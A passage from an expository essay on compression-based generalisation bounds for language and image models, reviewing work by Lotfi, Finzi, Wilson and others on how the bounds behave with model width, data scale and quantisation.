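These bounds are much lower, and they cover models that write coherent text. They are also lower than the bounds for simple models that predict each token by counting how often it follows particular sequences of at most a few tokens, which were at least 10.5 bits on the GPT-2 data. But in all three families, the bound rises with model size.

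The antibody models, which predict sequences of amino acids, give the clearest evidence about width. All three have 24 layers, and their hidden layers have 512, 768 and 1,024 units. Validation loss, which Lotfi and colleagues report on a different scale from the bounds, fell slightly, from 0.30 for the two narrower models to 0.28 for the widest. The bounds grow with width as a parameter-count bound would. They are close to a constant 0.83 bits plus a term proportional to width, which is 0.79 bits at 512 units and 1.58 bits at 1,024.

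The token-level guarantee is also narrower than a bound on ordinary test loss, because it covers new draws of the next token in contexts from the training data, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues estimated the loss on such draws for four sizes of GPT-2, using a LLaMA model to draw the new tokens. The estimates fell as the models grew, while the bound on this loss rose. The estimates also closely followed the models' performance on other tasks.

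### Language models trained on more data as they grow

The direction changes if the dataset grows with the model. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They took each model at the point in training when it had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly.

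Let M be the number of parameters, n the number of training tokens and q the number of bits stored per parameter. Apart from a negligible term, the complexity is

C = (M/n) · q · ln 2.

With losses in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the bound is

test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + s√C + √(2C) + loss from quantisation.

Here s measures how much the loss varies from token to token, beyond the variation expected under the model's own predictions. Earlier bounds multiplied the large factor ln V by √C. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that accounts for this variation, so ln V now multiplies the smaller number C. The test loss on the left is again an average over training contexts, for a quantised model whose predictions are mixed with some uniform guessing.

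They evaluated the bound at four bits per parameter and found that it fell as the models grew. Because M/n is fixed, C is about 0.14 at every size, so the second and fourth terms on the right always add up to about 2.0 nats. According to their fitted curve for s, the third term falls from about 0.25 nats at 100 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion. The loss from quantisation also shrinks, and any further fall in the bound comes from the training loss, which the bound takes as an input. For a typical model at three bits per parameter, they estimate that the bound is about 1.8 nats above a training loss of about 2 nats, whereas random guessing would give a loss of 11 nats.

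This is good evidence that the bound improves as people scale up models in practice, but not that the bound predicts the effect of width. Doubling the width at fixed depth roughly quadruples M, so if n stayed the same, C ln V would rise from 1.5 to 6.0 nats.

Finzi and colleagues also tried measuring complexity by how much a model has learned from its data. Suppose a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a model while the sender transmits the training text. Each token takes as many bits to send as the model's current loss on it, so the total is the area under the training curve. Subtracting the number of bits the same text would take with the final model gives an upper limit on the information in that model.

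For the Pythia models, this limit grew only as about M^0.5, so the complexity per token fell with scale. The resulting bounds were looser than those from quantisation at the sizes tested, although the fitted curves suggest that the new measure of complexity would become the smaller one at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters. But this improvement, too, comes from data. The usual scaling law for language models has the form

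loss = E + c₁/M^α + c₂/n^β.

The subtraction cancels the term in M, leaving a complexity per token proportional to n^(−β). For a fixed dataset, this part of the bound would be the same at every width.

Whether these models are overparameterised depends on whether each token or each document counts as an example. At 20 tokens per parameter, they have fewer parameters than training tokens, but large language models typically have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Most of them are also trained on each token about once, so extra size helps mainly by lowering the training loss, as in the image experiments of Vyas and colleagues. A bound on the gap between training and test loss does not predict that reduction.

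### Whether compressibility explains generalisation

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of all the Lotfi and Finzi papers above, makes the general case for these bounds in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that a learner can use a very flexible class of models as long as it prefers simple solutions, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias. In one example, he fits 15th-order polynomials with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. They do at least as well as quadratics and unpenalised 15th-order polynomials at every sample size he tries, on both simple and complicated data.

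Unlike Rademacher complexity, the countable-class bound depends only on the selected model's training error and code length. Wilson therefore argues that this decades-old theory can account for benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large models. The bound still holds if the code gives long descriptions to the models that training tends to select, but it is looser.

The experiments support part of this case. In the 2022 image study, Lotfi and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels no longer compressed well, and the bound rose to 100 per cent. Shuffling the pixels removed the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones, and the bounds reflected this. The PAC-Bayes measure that Zhang and Louis tested, which compares trained weights directly with a prior, did worse. It gave almost the same values for MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10,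 although the test errors were very different.

The case for these bounds is weakest on width. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are lower for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. A better compression method might reverse this trend, because the size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. In principle, a wider network need not be more complicated, because it can copy a narrower one. But training produces a different function from that copy, and nobody can compute the length of its shortest description. The experiments have come closest to a reversal with GPT-2, where the results are nearly flat across model sizes.

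A second objection is that a bound for a heavily compressed network does not explain the low error of the original. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether one can connect the two. Quantising an existing model keeps the compressed version closer to the original, but the bound then rises with width because each parameter adds to the encoded size.

A tight bound can also be misleading. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2 to 16.6 per cent by first training on 80 per cent of the data and using the result as the prior. The best bound then involved no further training, so it was just an estimate from held-out data. They conclude that only priors chosen without the data can help explain learning. Zhang and Louis argue that even the 2022 compression bound, the tightest they know of, fails in both its bias and its complexity components.

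A short code guarantees a small gap but does not explain why training finds a model with a short code. Finzi and colleagues say that their training curve shows that the model contains little information, but that their theory does not explain why the curve has that shape.
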